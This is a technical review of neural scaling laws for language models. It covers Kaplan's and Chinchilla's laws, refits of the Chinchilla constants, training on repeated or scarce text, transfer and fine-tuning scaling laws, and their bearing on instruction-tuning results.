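Kaplan and colleagues measured how well models predict the next token of web pages on average, while Wang and colleagues scored instruction-tuned models' answers to unseen tasks. A model can get better at predicting web text, for example by getting names and dates right more often, without improving at grammar correction or word analogies.

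Kaplan and colleagues trained models only on WebText2 and measured their loss on books, Wikipedia and general web pages. The loss fell with model size at nearly the same rate, so the gains extend to other kinds of text. The result does not cover tasks that a user describes in an instruction, and they explicitly left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on language tasks. They added that a smooth trend in the loss could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

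Converting between the loss trend and the score trend requires a formula linking the two, and the choice of formula determines the shape of the result. Suppose the loss follows Kaplan's law and the score rises by 12 points, about the Tk-Instruct slope, when the model grows from 1 to 10 billion parameters.

- If the score depends linearly on the loss, each further tenfold increase adds 16 percent less than the one before, so the gains are 12, 10.1 and 8.5 points.
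- If the score depends linearly on the logarithm of the loss, every tenfold increase adds 12 points, and the trend is log-linear.

Kaplan's power law produces the log-linear trend that Wang and colleagues reported only if task scores change linearly with the logarithm of the loss, and even then the trend would not hold as the loss approached a floor. The pretraining experiments provide no evidence for that relationship. The T5 models in Tk-Instruct also learned to fill in hidden spans of text instead of predicting each next token, so their pretraining loss is not the quantity in Kaplan's formula. The log-linear trend on unseen tasks is therefore only analogous to the scaling laws, and the evidence for it has to come from task scores.

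## Chinchilla and after: how much data a larger model needs

By 2022 the largest models were consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend extra computation mostly on size. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether smaller models trained on more text would have done better in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a model twice as large needs twice as much text.

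### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the model size and number of training tokens that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. They estimated this in three ways:

- They trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters for four different lengths each, and picked the run with the lowest loss at each level of computation.
- They set nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 arithmetic operations and trained models of many sizes on each, with fewer tokens for the larger ones. At every budget the loss formed a valley, because the smallest models lacked parameters and the largest lacked training.
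- They fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs.

The formula has the same form as Rosenfeld and colleagues' and is now known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is again the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the extra loss from having only N parameters and only D training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

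| Estimate | Growth in parameters with ten times the computation | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best run at each level | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Valleys at nine budgets | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
| Fitted formula | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which normally falls towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and treated the loss partway through a run as the result of a shorter run. A model stopped partway does worse than one whose schedule ends there, because its learning rate has not yet been lowered. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best split of compute between model size and training data shifts somewhat with scale.

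*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* also compares its recommendation directly with Kaplan's. For 10^21 operations, Kaplan's law recommends about 4.7 billion parameters and the paper's own law about 2.9 billion. Of two models trained at close to these sizes, the smaller finished with the lower loss.

The larger test was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. It was a quarter the size of Gopher and used the same computation, but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6 percent on the MMLU exams, compared with 60.0 for Gopher, and 65.1 compared with 54.4 on 62 varied tasks from the BIG-bench collection. Some of the advantage may come from other changes. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and stored its parameters more precisely during training, and those changes improved a 680-million-parameter model in a separate test.

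### Deriving the compute-optimal split

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Computing a prediction takes a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, and working out the adjustments costs twice as much again. The total computation is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D

With C fixed, making the model 1 percent larger means training on 1 percent fewer tokens. The size term of the loss then falls by about α percent, and the data term rises by about β percent. At the best split the two changes cancel:

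α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half. Ten times the computation then buys a model 3.2 times larger trained on 3.2 times as many tokens, and the number of tokens per parameter never changes. If α is larger than β, the best number of tokens per parameter rises slowly with the budget.

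The familiar rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the first estimate, which gives 20.2 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model, 205 billion for 10 billion parameters and 3.7 trillion for 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. The same paper's fitted formula gives 27 billion, 410 billion and 12 trillion tokens for the same sizes, so the two estimates differ more than threefold at the size of GPT-3.

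### Gains from size when text is scarce

The formula also predicts how much a larger model gains when the amount of text stays fixed. The losses below use the published constants, and the last column gives the corresponding gain under Kaplan's joint formula.

| Training tokens | Loss at 1 billion parameters | Loss at 10 billion | Gain from size | Share of reducible loss removed | Gain under Kaplan's formula |
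|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.69 | 2.50 | 0.19 | 19% | 0.19 |
| 1 trillion | 2.22 | 2.03 | 0.19 | 36% | 0.37 |

The gain is 0.19 in both rows because the Chinchilla law has separate terms for size and data, so the data term cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. With little text, the gain is a smaller share of the reducible loss, because most of that loss comes from the data term, which a larger model cannot reduce. Kaplan's formula puts size and data inside a single power, so scarce text reduces the gain itself. At 1 billion tokens, Kaplan's formula gives a gain of only 0.04, while the Chinchilla law still gives 0.19.

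Part of the difference comes from the definition of D. For Kaplan, D is the number of distinct tokens, which a model could process many times. For Hoffmann and colleagues, it is the number of tokens processed, nearly all of them for the first time.

Under the Chinchilla law, adding parameters while training on the same tokens always lowers the loss, but never below E + B/D^β, which is 2.34 for 10 billion tokens. If the training computation is fixed instead, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, and the loss starts to rise once the harm from fewer tokens outweighs the benefit of more parameters.

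Neither formula can represent overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. In both formulas, the loss falls whenever N or D rises, and neither includes the number of passes over the text (epochs). The Chinchilla law predicts that every extra pass lowers the loss if D counts repeated tokens as new, and that extra passes have no effect if D counts only distinct tokens. The experiments behind the formulas were also unlikely to show overfitting, since Kaplan and colleagues stopped training when the test loss stopped improving and Hoffmann and colleagues mostly used each token once.

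### Refitting the law

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI investigated why the fitted formula disagreed with the other two estimates. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a published graph by reading off each point's position and colour, then fitted the same formula again.

| Constant | Original, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|
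| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two errors. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, their fitting program had stopped before reaching the best constants, as they later confirmed. The early stop also explains the narrow margin of error they reported for the growth exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required some 600,000 training runs.

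With the refitted constants, the derivation above gives about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens for Chinchilla's training compute, almost exactly what DeepMind used. The predicted gain from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters remains about 0.2, so the correction affects the amount of text a model needs far more than the gain from size.

The refit also puts Gopher's loss only about 0.03 above Chinchilla's, though the two models differ by 7.6 points on MMLU. The loss changes little near the best split of compute between parameters and data, so a developer can miss the ideal ratio by a fair margin without raising the loss much.

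The refit leaves out five runs with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of models trained with similar computation. The formula fits these runs badly, so its prediction that the gain from size doesn't depend on data is least reliable for models with the least training text for their size.

Even the corrected ratio is uncertain at large scale. For models trained with 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues consider any ratio from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter compatible with the data.

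In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) examined a different weakness, the original paper's parameter counts, which differ by up to 15.2 percent from those a standard formula gives for the same networks. They refitted the law with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter in all three. Deliberately multiplying every count by a constant changed the ratio but kept it nearly the same at every compute budget, whereas adding a constant to every count made the ratio rise or fall with the budget.

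An added constant is a realistic error because researchers disagree about whether to count the tables that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model's parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Pearce and Song in which including those tables raised the fitted size exponent from 0.135 to 0.366. Kaplan and colleagues left the tables out, which may partly explain their low exponent.

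According to *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, the best parameter count grows in proportion to the amount of text measured in bytes, not tokens. A common tokenizer averages 4.57 bytes per token, so 20 tokens per parameter is about 91 bytes per parameter. If tokens were half as long, the same number of bytes would be about 40 tokens per parameter.

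Under the refitted law, two families of models can also gain differently from the same increase in size. If models of 1 billion and 10 billion parameters both train on a trillion tokens, the larger has a loss 0.20 lower. If each trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the difference is 0.40, because the larger model also gets ten times as much text. A trend in parameter count therefore depends on how much pretraining text the developer used at each size.

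### Reading the same text again

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows 3% a year while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples. Developers therefore often train on the same text more than once. Even Chinchilla went through its small Wikipedia collection 3.4 times.

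Muennighoff, Rush and Barak (2025) examined repetition in about 400 training runs, in the journal version of a 2023 study. (Muennighoff also led the BLOOM experiments on instruction tuning.) For the same amount of computation, training up to four times on the same text gave almost the same loss as training on new text. With more repetition, the value of further computation eventually fell to zero. Their law converts repeated tokens into a smaller number of effective new ones:

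effective tokens = U × [1 + k × (1 - e^(-(R-1)/k))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes over them, and k is a fitted constant. A later fit to web text gave k = 7.75. With that value, four passes are equivalent to one pass over about 3.5U distinct tokens, and 16 passes are equivalent to one pass over 7.6U. The equivalent amount never exceeds 8.75U, however many passes are made.

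Similarly, once a model exceeds the compute-optimal size for its distinct text, the law counts each further parameter for less. With the published constant of 5.31, the model's effective size can never exceed about 6.3 times that optimum. Adding parameters therefore helps less and less, but under this law it never makes the model worse.

In practice, a larger model can do worse than a smaller one when distinct training text is limited. Kim and colleagues trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million distinct tokens of web text. With a standard training recipe, making the model about ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, even though they tuned the number of passes over the text for each size. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one. The refitted Chinchilla law predicts that the loss falls by about 0.37 between the smallest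 and largest of these sizes, whatever the amount of text.

Most of the missing gain returned with stronger regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely. They used weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual 0.1. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes all tuned for each size, the loss fell steadily and followed

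loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The fitted loss drops by about 0.3 between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters, close to the Chinchilla prediction. But its exponent is about three times larger, so the gains run out sooner. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is already within 0.04 of its floor, whereas the Chinchilla law predicts another 0.18 from the next tenfold increase. For 200 million tokens, then, the tuned models never quite stop gaining from size, but beyond 1.4 billion parameters there is almost nothing left to gain.

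The floor of 3.43 applies to single models trained this way, and Kim and colleagues found two better ways to use scarce text than enlarging a single model. The first was to train several models separately on the same tokens and average their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each, 900 million in total, reached a loss below 3.43, the floor the formula gives for a single model of unlimited size. Increasing both the number of models and their size lowered the estimated floor to 3.17. The second way was to use eight of the 300-million-parameter models to generate extra training text for a new model of the same size, which reached a loss of 3.36.

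### Putting a price on repetition

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added overfitting to the Chinchilla law as a separate cost. They trained hundreds of models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, with up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × R)^β + P × (R - 1) × N/U

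This version of the law counts repeated tokens in full in the data term, so they still help, but it adds a penalty for each extra pass over the text. The penalty is larger for big models and small datasets. With a single pass it is zero, and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. Fitted to runs with repeated text, this version accounted for 95 percent of the variation in loss, compared with 58 percent for the effective-token law.

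Because one term falls with N and another rises, the law gives a size beyond which a larger model has a higher loss. Setting the slope in N to zero gives

N = [α × A × U / (P × (R - 1))]^(1/(1+α))

With their constants for ordinary weight decay (A = 216.6, α = 0.30 and P = 0.023), a developer who makes four training passes over 200 million tokens should use at most about 470 million parameters. A version of the law with four penalty constants, which fits better, puts the limit at about 620 million. Both limits are broadly in line with the results of Kim and colleagues' standard recipe, in which a model with 600 million parameters beat one with 1.4 billion trained on the same amount of text. In the simple version, ten times as much text multiplies the limit by about 5.9.

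Stronger weight decay also raises the parameter limit. Ten times the usual weight decay cut P by about 70 percent, which raises the limit from 470 million to about 1.3 billion parameters for the same text and number of passes. It also raised the loss of models that trained on their text only once, so it helps only when text is scarce enough for overfitting to matter.

The law was also useful for choosing a model before training it. With limits of 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, Lovelace and colleagues used each of three laws to choose a model, then trained it.

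| Law followed | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The largest model performed best, although it had more than four parameters for every distinct token. When a developer has plenty of computation but little text, training a larger model for fewer passes can use the computation better than repeating the text more times. Muennighoff and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, favouring smaller models trained for more passes.

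Lovelace and colleagues attribute the reversal to the choice of constants. The earlier study had taken its Chinchilla constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' data, and these accounted for only 71 percent of the variation in its own single-pass runs. Constants refitted to those runs accounted for 99 percent. With the refitted constants, the limit on effective size practically disappeared (its constant rose from 5.31 to 3,294), and the effective-token law also implied using larger models. The apparent saturation of large models had mostly been a result of the poorly fitted baseline.

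### When the text grows with the model

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the idea of effective tokens but let the ceiling k vary with the model and its text. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion distinct tokens and found

k ∝ (U/N)^-0.42 × N^-0.41

At a fixed number of distinct tokens per parameter, the ceiling k on the value of repeated data is about 61 percent lower for a model ten times larger. By the paper's extrapolation, four passes are right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 distinct tokens per parameter, and larger models should make fewer. For a fixed text, however, the formula's two exponents nearly cancel, leaving k proportional to N^0.01. Under this formula, the value of repetition therefore depends on the amount of text and hardly at all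 on model size, though the margins of error around both exponents are wide.

They sort training runs by what limits them. A run is compute-bound if further passes over the same text would still lower its loss. It is data-bound if, for a model of that size, only new text would help, and model-bound if only more parameters would. Their formula keeps the size term of the Chinchilla law, so it always predicts a lower loss for a larger model, even when the training text is fixed.

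Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that this prediction fails for heavy repetition. A law that discounts repeated tokens can give them zero value but not negative value, so it never predicts a higher loss than a single pass over the same text would give. In their experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs that had a matching single-pass run ended with a higher loss than that run. An effective-token law missed the measured losses by 13 percent on average, compared with 3 percent for a Chinchilla law with an added repetition penalty.

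The increase in loss that Chai and Xiong measured depends on nearly the same quantity as Lovelace and colleagues' penalty, the number of extra passes times N/U. Four passes at 20 training tokens per parameter raised the loss by only about 0.01 bits per byte, or roughly 0.03 in the loss units used above, which agrees with the finding that a few passes are nearly as good as new text. Chai and Xiong also found that showing a model each portion of text several times in a row, instead of once per pass, raised the loss much more, by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

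The effect of model size on the best number of passes over the data depends on whether the number of distinct tokens, U, grows with the parameter count, N. When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same billion distinct tokens, the number of passes that gave the lowest loss fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. When they gave each model 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter instead, the best number of passes on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier studies that seemed to disagree about whether larger models tolerate less repetition had mostly held different quantities fixed.

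Chai and Xiong's fitted law also gives the best model size for a fixed amount of text. For 500 million distinct tokens, the lowest predicted loss is at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. For a billion tokens, it is at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes. Beyond those points, adding parameters or passes raises the loss.

Lovelace and colleagues' best model for 500 million tokens had 2.2 billion parameters, which is more than ten times larger. The two results cover different ranges of training tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong considered only models with at least 5, counting repeats, while the 2.2-billion-parameter model had about 0.7. Chai and Xiong also used no weight decay. They acknowledge that larger models below their range might do better, and that strong weight decay can keep the loss falling as models grow.

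## Scaling laws for transfer: why pretrained models gain from size when data are scarce

The limits described in the previous section apply to models trained only on the scarce text. Instruction tuning starts from a pretrained model, so a shortage of tuning examples may hold it back less. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much pretraining helps and how that benefit changes with model size. They studied fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model, of which instruction tuning is one form.

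### Learning Python after ordinary text

The researchers, at OpenAI, gave Transformers of many sizes three kinds of training:

- Python code alone, from scratch
- ordinary text from web pages, Wikipedia and books, then Python
- an equal mix of ordinary text and code in other programming languages, then Python

Model sizes and amounts of Python each covered a roughly ten-thousand-fold range, and training continued until the loss on held-out Python stopped improving.

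With a small, fixed amount of Python code, models trained from scratch improved with size only up to a point. Pretrained models given the same code kept improving with size, though more slowly than when Python code was plentiful.

Hernandez and colleagues expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the extra Python that a model of the same size, trained on Python alone, would need to match the fine-tuned model's loss. If a model fine-tuned on 1 million characters does as well as one trained from scratch on 50 million, D_T is 49 million characters. Their measurements followed

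D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Hernandez and colleagues give the example of a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. In the formula, N^0.38 is about 774 and (D_F)^0.18 is about 9.7, so D_T is about 142 million characters, and pretraining effectively multiplies the Python data by about 470. Their graph shows a multiplier of about 1,000 for the same model. The formula is fitted to all their runs, so it can be off by a factor of two at a single point.

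The multiplier is approximately

D_T / D_F = k × N^β / (D_F)^(1-α)

Increasing the amount of Python tenfold raises D_T only 1.5-fold, so the multiplier in the example falls from 470 to about 70. Increasing the parameter count tenfold instead raises D_T 2.4-fold and the multiplier to about 1,100.

A trace of Python in the pretraining text could have produced the same pattern. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of the text. To check, the researchers added that much Python to the text. If hidden Python had explained the whole benefit, the effective data would have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, so most of the original benefit came from the ordinary text.

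### Ten times the parameters for a hundred times the data

Suppose one developer makes the model C times larger and another collects M times as much Python. The first multiplies D_T by C^β and the second by M^α. The two are equal when

M = C^(β/α)

The measured exponents give β/α = 2.1, so making a model ten times larger has about the same effect as using 130 times as much fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues round β/α to 2, which gives their figure of 100 times.

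Equal D_T means equal loss only if the models are data-limited, because D_T compares each pretrained model with a model of the same size trained from scratch. When data are scarce, small and large models trained from scratch on the same amount of Python code reach the same loss, so D_T can be compared across model sizes.

The formula also explains the gentler slope. Hernandez and colleagues suggest putting D_T in place of the number of training tokens in Kaplan's joint law. When fine-tuning data are the bottleneck, that law reduces to

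L ≈ [Dc / (k × (D_F)^α × N^β)]^αD

so the loss falls as N^(-β × αD). With Kaplan's αD of about 0.10, the exponent is about 0.04, and each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by about 9 percent. Kaplan's law gives 16 percent when text is unlimited and almost nothing when a model trained from scratch has run out of data. These percentages are only illustrative, because Kaplan's law fitted the from-scratch Python runs too poorly for Hernandez and colleagues to build on it.

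Pretraining on a mixture of text and other code left β at 0.38 but lowered α to 0.096 and raised k to 210,000. Hernandez and colleagues infer that β depends on the network design and the target, while α measures how close the pretraining data are to the target, with smaller values meaning closer. At 300,000 characters, the mixture gives about 3.8 times as much effective data as text alone. The exchange rate is also much higher, with a tenfold larger model now equivalent to about 9,000 times as much Python. It rose because extra Python helps less when pretraining has already supplied more of what it teaches, not because size helps more.

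A later test on medical data casts doubt on α as a measure of closeness, and the formula seems to carry over to new fields better than its constants do. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fits the same formula to models of heart recordings and reports exponents of 1.78, 1.85 and 2.59 for fine-tuning data on three diagnostic data sets. Ten times as much fine-tuning data therefore raises D_T at least 60-fold, so the multiplier grows with more data instead of shrinking. By the earlier reading, such large exponents would make the pretraining and target data very distant, although both are heart recordings.

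### When pretraining gets in the way

The law holds only when fine-tuning data are scarce. Hernandez and colleagues' fit covers data sets up to a tenth of D(N), which they define as the amount of Python code that brings a model of size N within 1 percent of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python code.

With far more Python, pretraining hurt small models. Models of 1 million parameters trained from scratch on more than 100 million characters beat pretrained models of the same size. Small pretrained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times D(N). Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because pretraining seems to leave the parameters in a state that makes them adapt poorly. They did not test whether better training settings would fix it, and they say large models might behave differently.

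Ossification is unlikely to matter much in instruction tuning, which uses little data, but a related problem does arise. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, instruction-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, from different points in pretraining. The untuned model kept improving throughout pretraining. After tuning, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on a standard set of science questions. It performed at the level of the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

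The suspected mechanism is that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more fragile, nearly the reverse of ossification, so tuning erases old abilities more easily. Springer and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of small models and found that the same amount of noise did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained. Once the damage from tuning grows faster than the benefit of more text, longer pretraining makes the tuned model worse.

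They saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 2,500 when the smaller model began to decline, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to show the problem. If the decline does depend on tokens per parameter, it could distort how performance appears to scale with size. In a family of models trained on the same amount of text, tuning would harm the smallest models most, so tuned scores would rise more steeply with size than untuned scores.

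The training recipe may partly explain this fragility. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute it to lowering the learning rate late in pretraining, which leaves the model at a point where small changes to its parameters raise the loss steeply. In four models of 1 billion parameters, instruction tuning always reduced general abilities, but a low learning rate during tuning reduced them less than a high one, even when both fitted the tuning data equally well. Experiments that use a fixed tuning recipe can therefore underestimate how much a small model can retain.

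### Size and data in later laws

Hernandez and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured only the loss on a single target and had not studied supervised tasks, where each input has a correct answer. They also used training settings chosen for other purposes, and on the smallest data sets training ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, took up supervised tasks. At Google, they pretrained models of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to translate English into German or Chinese and to summarize news. Their law is

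L = A / (N^α × D^β) + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and E is the irreducible loss. Size and data multiply each other here, whereas the Chinchilla law adds their effects. In the data-limited case, the combined formula that Hernandez and colleagues proposed has the same multiplicative shape, with no floor.

In a multiplicative law, a larger model removes a fixed share of the reducible loss, so the gap between small and large models shrinks as examples accumulate. For translation into Chinese, β is 0.14, so ten times as many examples narrow the gap by about 28 percent. ZeroPrompt's gap shrank by 85 percent with only eight times as many tasks, so a law of this kind would explain little of that result even if the study's scores tracked loss.

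The evidence for a multiplicative law over an additive one is moderate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that the multiplicative law predicted held-out translation results somewhat better, with a mean error for German of 0.0048, compared with 0.0079 for the additive law. The additive law was marginally better for summarization.

Two later studies support the idea that the effects of model size and fine-tuning data on loss multiply. In one of them, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on data from companies' own tasks. Tripling the examples from 5,000 to 15,000 cut the loss by about 20 percent on one task and 8 percent on another, and the percentage reduction on each task was nearly the same at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Across six models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the loss fell with model size as a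 power law with a floor. The exponents were between 0.40 and 0.51 when all the parameters were trained, but they have wide margins of error because the fits used only six model sizes.

In *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, Fu and Zhan (2026) trained models to match questions with the passages that answer them. They tested 35 combinations of model size and data, with 0.5 million to 86 million parameters and 5,000 to 320,000 question-passage pairs. They trained each model repeatedly on its pairs until it began to overfit, then recorded its lowest loss. The predictions of a multiplicative law differed from these losses by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.076 for an additive law.

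The exponents from these studies give exchange rates between size and data, by the same calculation as for Python.

| Target | Exponent for size | Exponent for data | Data worth as much as ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 0.38 | 0.18 | About 130 times |
| English to German | 0.52 | 0.15 | About 2,900 times |
| English to Chinese | 0.34 | 0.14 | About 270 times |
| News summaries | 0.24 | 0.087 | About 570 times |
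| Search | 0.16 | 0.21 | About 6 times |

The Python exponents describe effective data and the others describe loss, but their ratios have the same meaning. The last column raises ten to the power of a ratio, so small errors change it a lot. Because the German exponents are rounded to two digits, the true German figure could be anywhere between about 2,100 and 4,200. The difference between search and the rest is still too large to be explained by rounding. Much of it may come from the search models, which were hundreds of times smaller than the translation models, or from the unusual loss used for search, which measures how well a model picks the right passage from a set.

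Even for search, a larger model was the better use of computation. Fu and Zhan calculate that computation used to enlarge the model reduced the loss 1.46 times as efficiently as computation used on new pairs, because the larger model needed fewer training steps to reach its lowest loss. An 86-million-parameter model with about half the data of a 26-million-parameter model reached a loss of 0.690, compared with 0.720 for the smaller model, and used 8 percent more computation. The calculation excludes the computation used to pretrain the larger model.

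The amount of pretraining text also matters, but less than model size. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured exponents of 0.21, 0.17 and 0.11 for it on the three tasks, each at most half the exponent for model size. The true exponents may be smaller still, because the team measured them on partly pretrained models, which do worse than models whose training was planned to end at that point. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports the opposite order for images, with pretraining data mattering most, then model size, then fine-tuning data.

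### What pretraining cannot supply

The laws so far let pretraining and size help indefinitely. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, adds a limit to what pretraining can do. For Epoch AI, Barnett took a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family at 15 points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each version on five data sets, for 750 runs in all. The law is

L = (A/p^α + G) / f^β + E

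where p is the number of pretraining steps and f the number of fine-tuning tokens. G is the transfer gap, the part of the difficulty that remains after unlimited pretraining and that only fine-tuning data can reduce.

The gap was 0.17 for mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies from an invented world, whose facts no pretraining text could contain. By the end of Pythia's pretraining, the term A/p^α for the biographies had fallen to about 0.05. With 100 tokens of fine-tuning data, unlimited further pretraining would lower the loss by only about 0.03, while increasing the fine-tuning data to 1,000 tokens would lower it by 0.37.

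The gap was only 0.55 for the genome of a house cat, even though it has little in common with English, so the gap does not simply measure distance. Barnett attributes the low value to the genome having so little learnable structure that there is almost nothing to transfer.

Barnett used only one model size because varying it as well was too expensive, so we cannot tell from the study whether larger models have smaller gaps. Barnett speculates that they do, which would explain why pretrained models keep gaining from size. The fine-tuning sets also had only 10 to 1,100 tokens, far fewer than FLAN's.

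### Repeating the fine-tuning examples

When examples are scarce, developers often train on them several times. O'Neill and colleagues found that loss was lowest after about two passes, and that the best number of passes barely changed as they added examples. Replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with fresh examples from a set of 10,000 lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16 percent on average.

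The models' scores on the trained task held steady or rose through eight passes over the training data, even as the loss got worse. But the models followed general instructions less often, with the rate in one case falling from 73 percent after two passes to 34 percent after eight.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* that repeating training data can greatly improve task scores. They tuned models on long worked solutions and kept the number of updates at 51,200. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,600 solutions for 32 passes averaged 39 percent on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, compared with 17 percent after one pass over 51,200 solutions. The scores differed partly because the single-pass model finished only 24 percent of its answers, compared with 89 percent after 32 passes. As with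 the first examples in Tk-Instruct, much of the gain came from producing an answer in the required form.

The number of passes also changes the apparent benefit of size. The scores below are averages over the same tests for two Qwen3 models, always with 51,200 updates.

| Passes | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 15.0 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 18.9 | 2.7 |
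| 8 | 29.1 | 33.4 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 25.7 | 37.6 | 11.9 |
| 128 | 12.4 | 30.4 | 18.0 |

The smaller model memorized its examples sooner and peaked at 8 passes, while the larger one peaked at 16. When each is measured at its peak, the gain from size is 8.5 points. If both were trained for the same number of passes, the measured gain could be anything from 2.7 to 18 points, depending on the number chosen. The same problem could affect any study that tunes all its model sizes with one recipe, as Wang and colleagues did for four of their five sizes.

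### One target and many tasks

In both fine-tuning on one target and instruction tuning, pretraining supplies most of the ability, the new data are few, and a larger model can substitute for more data. Based on the slopes in the Tk-Instruct experiment, making the model ten times larger helps about as much as using 26 times as many tuning tasks, which is between the figures for search and Python.

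But that rate is measured against the number of tasks, while the fine-tuning laws use the number of examples from the target task. Under every law in this section, more target-task examples help, whereas in Tk-Instruct, extra instances of the tuning tasks soon stopped helping.

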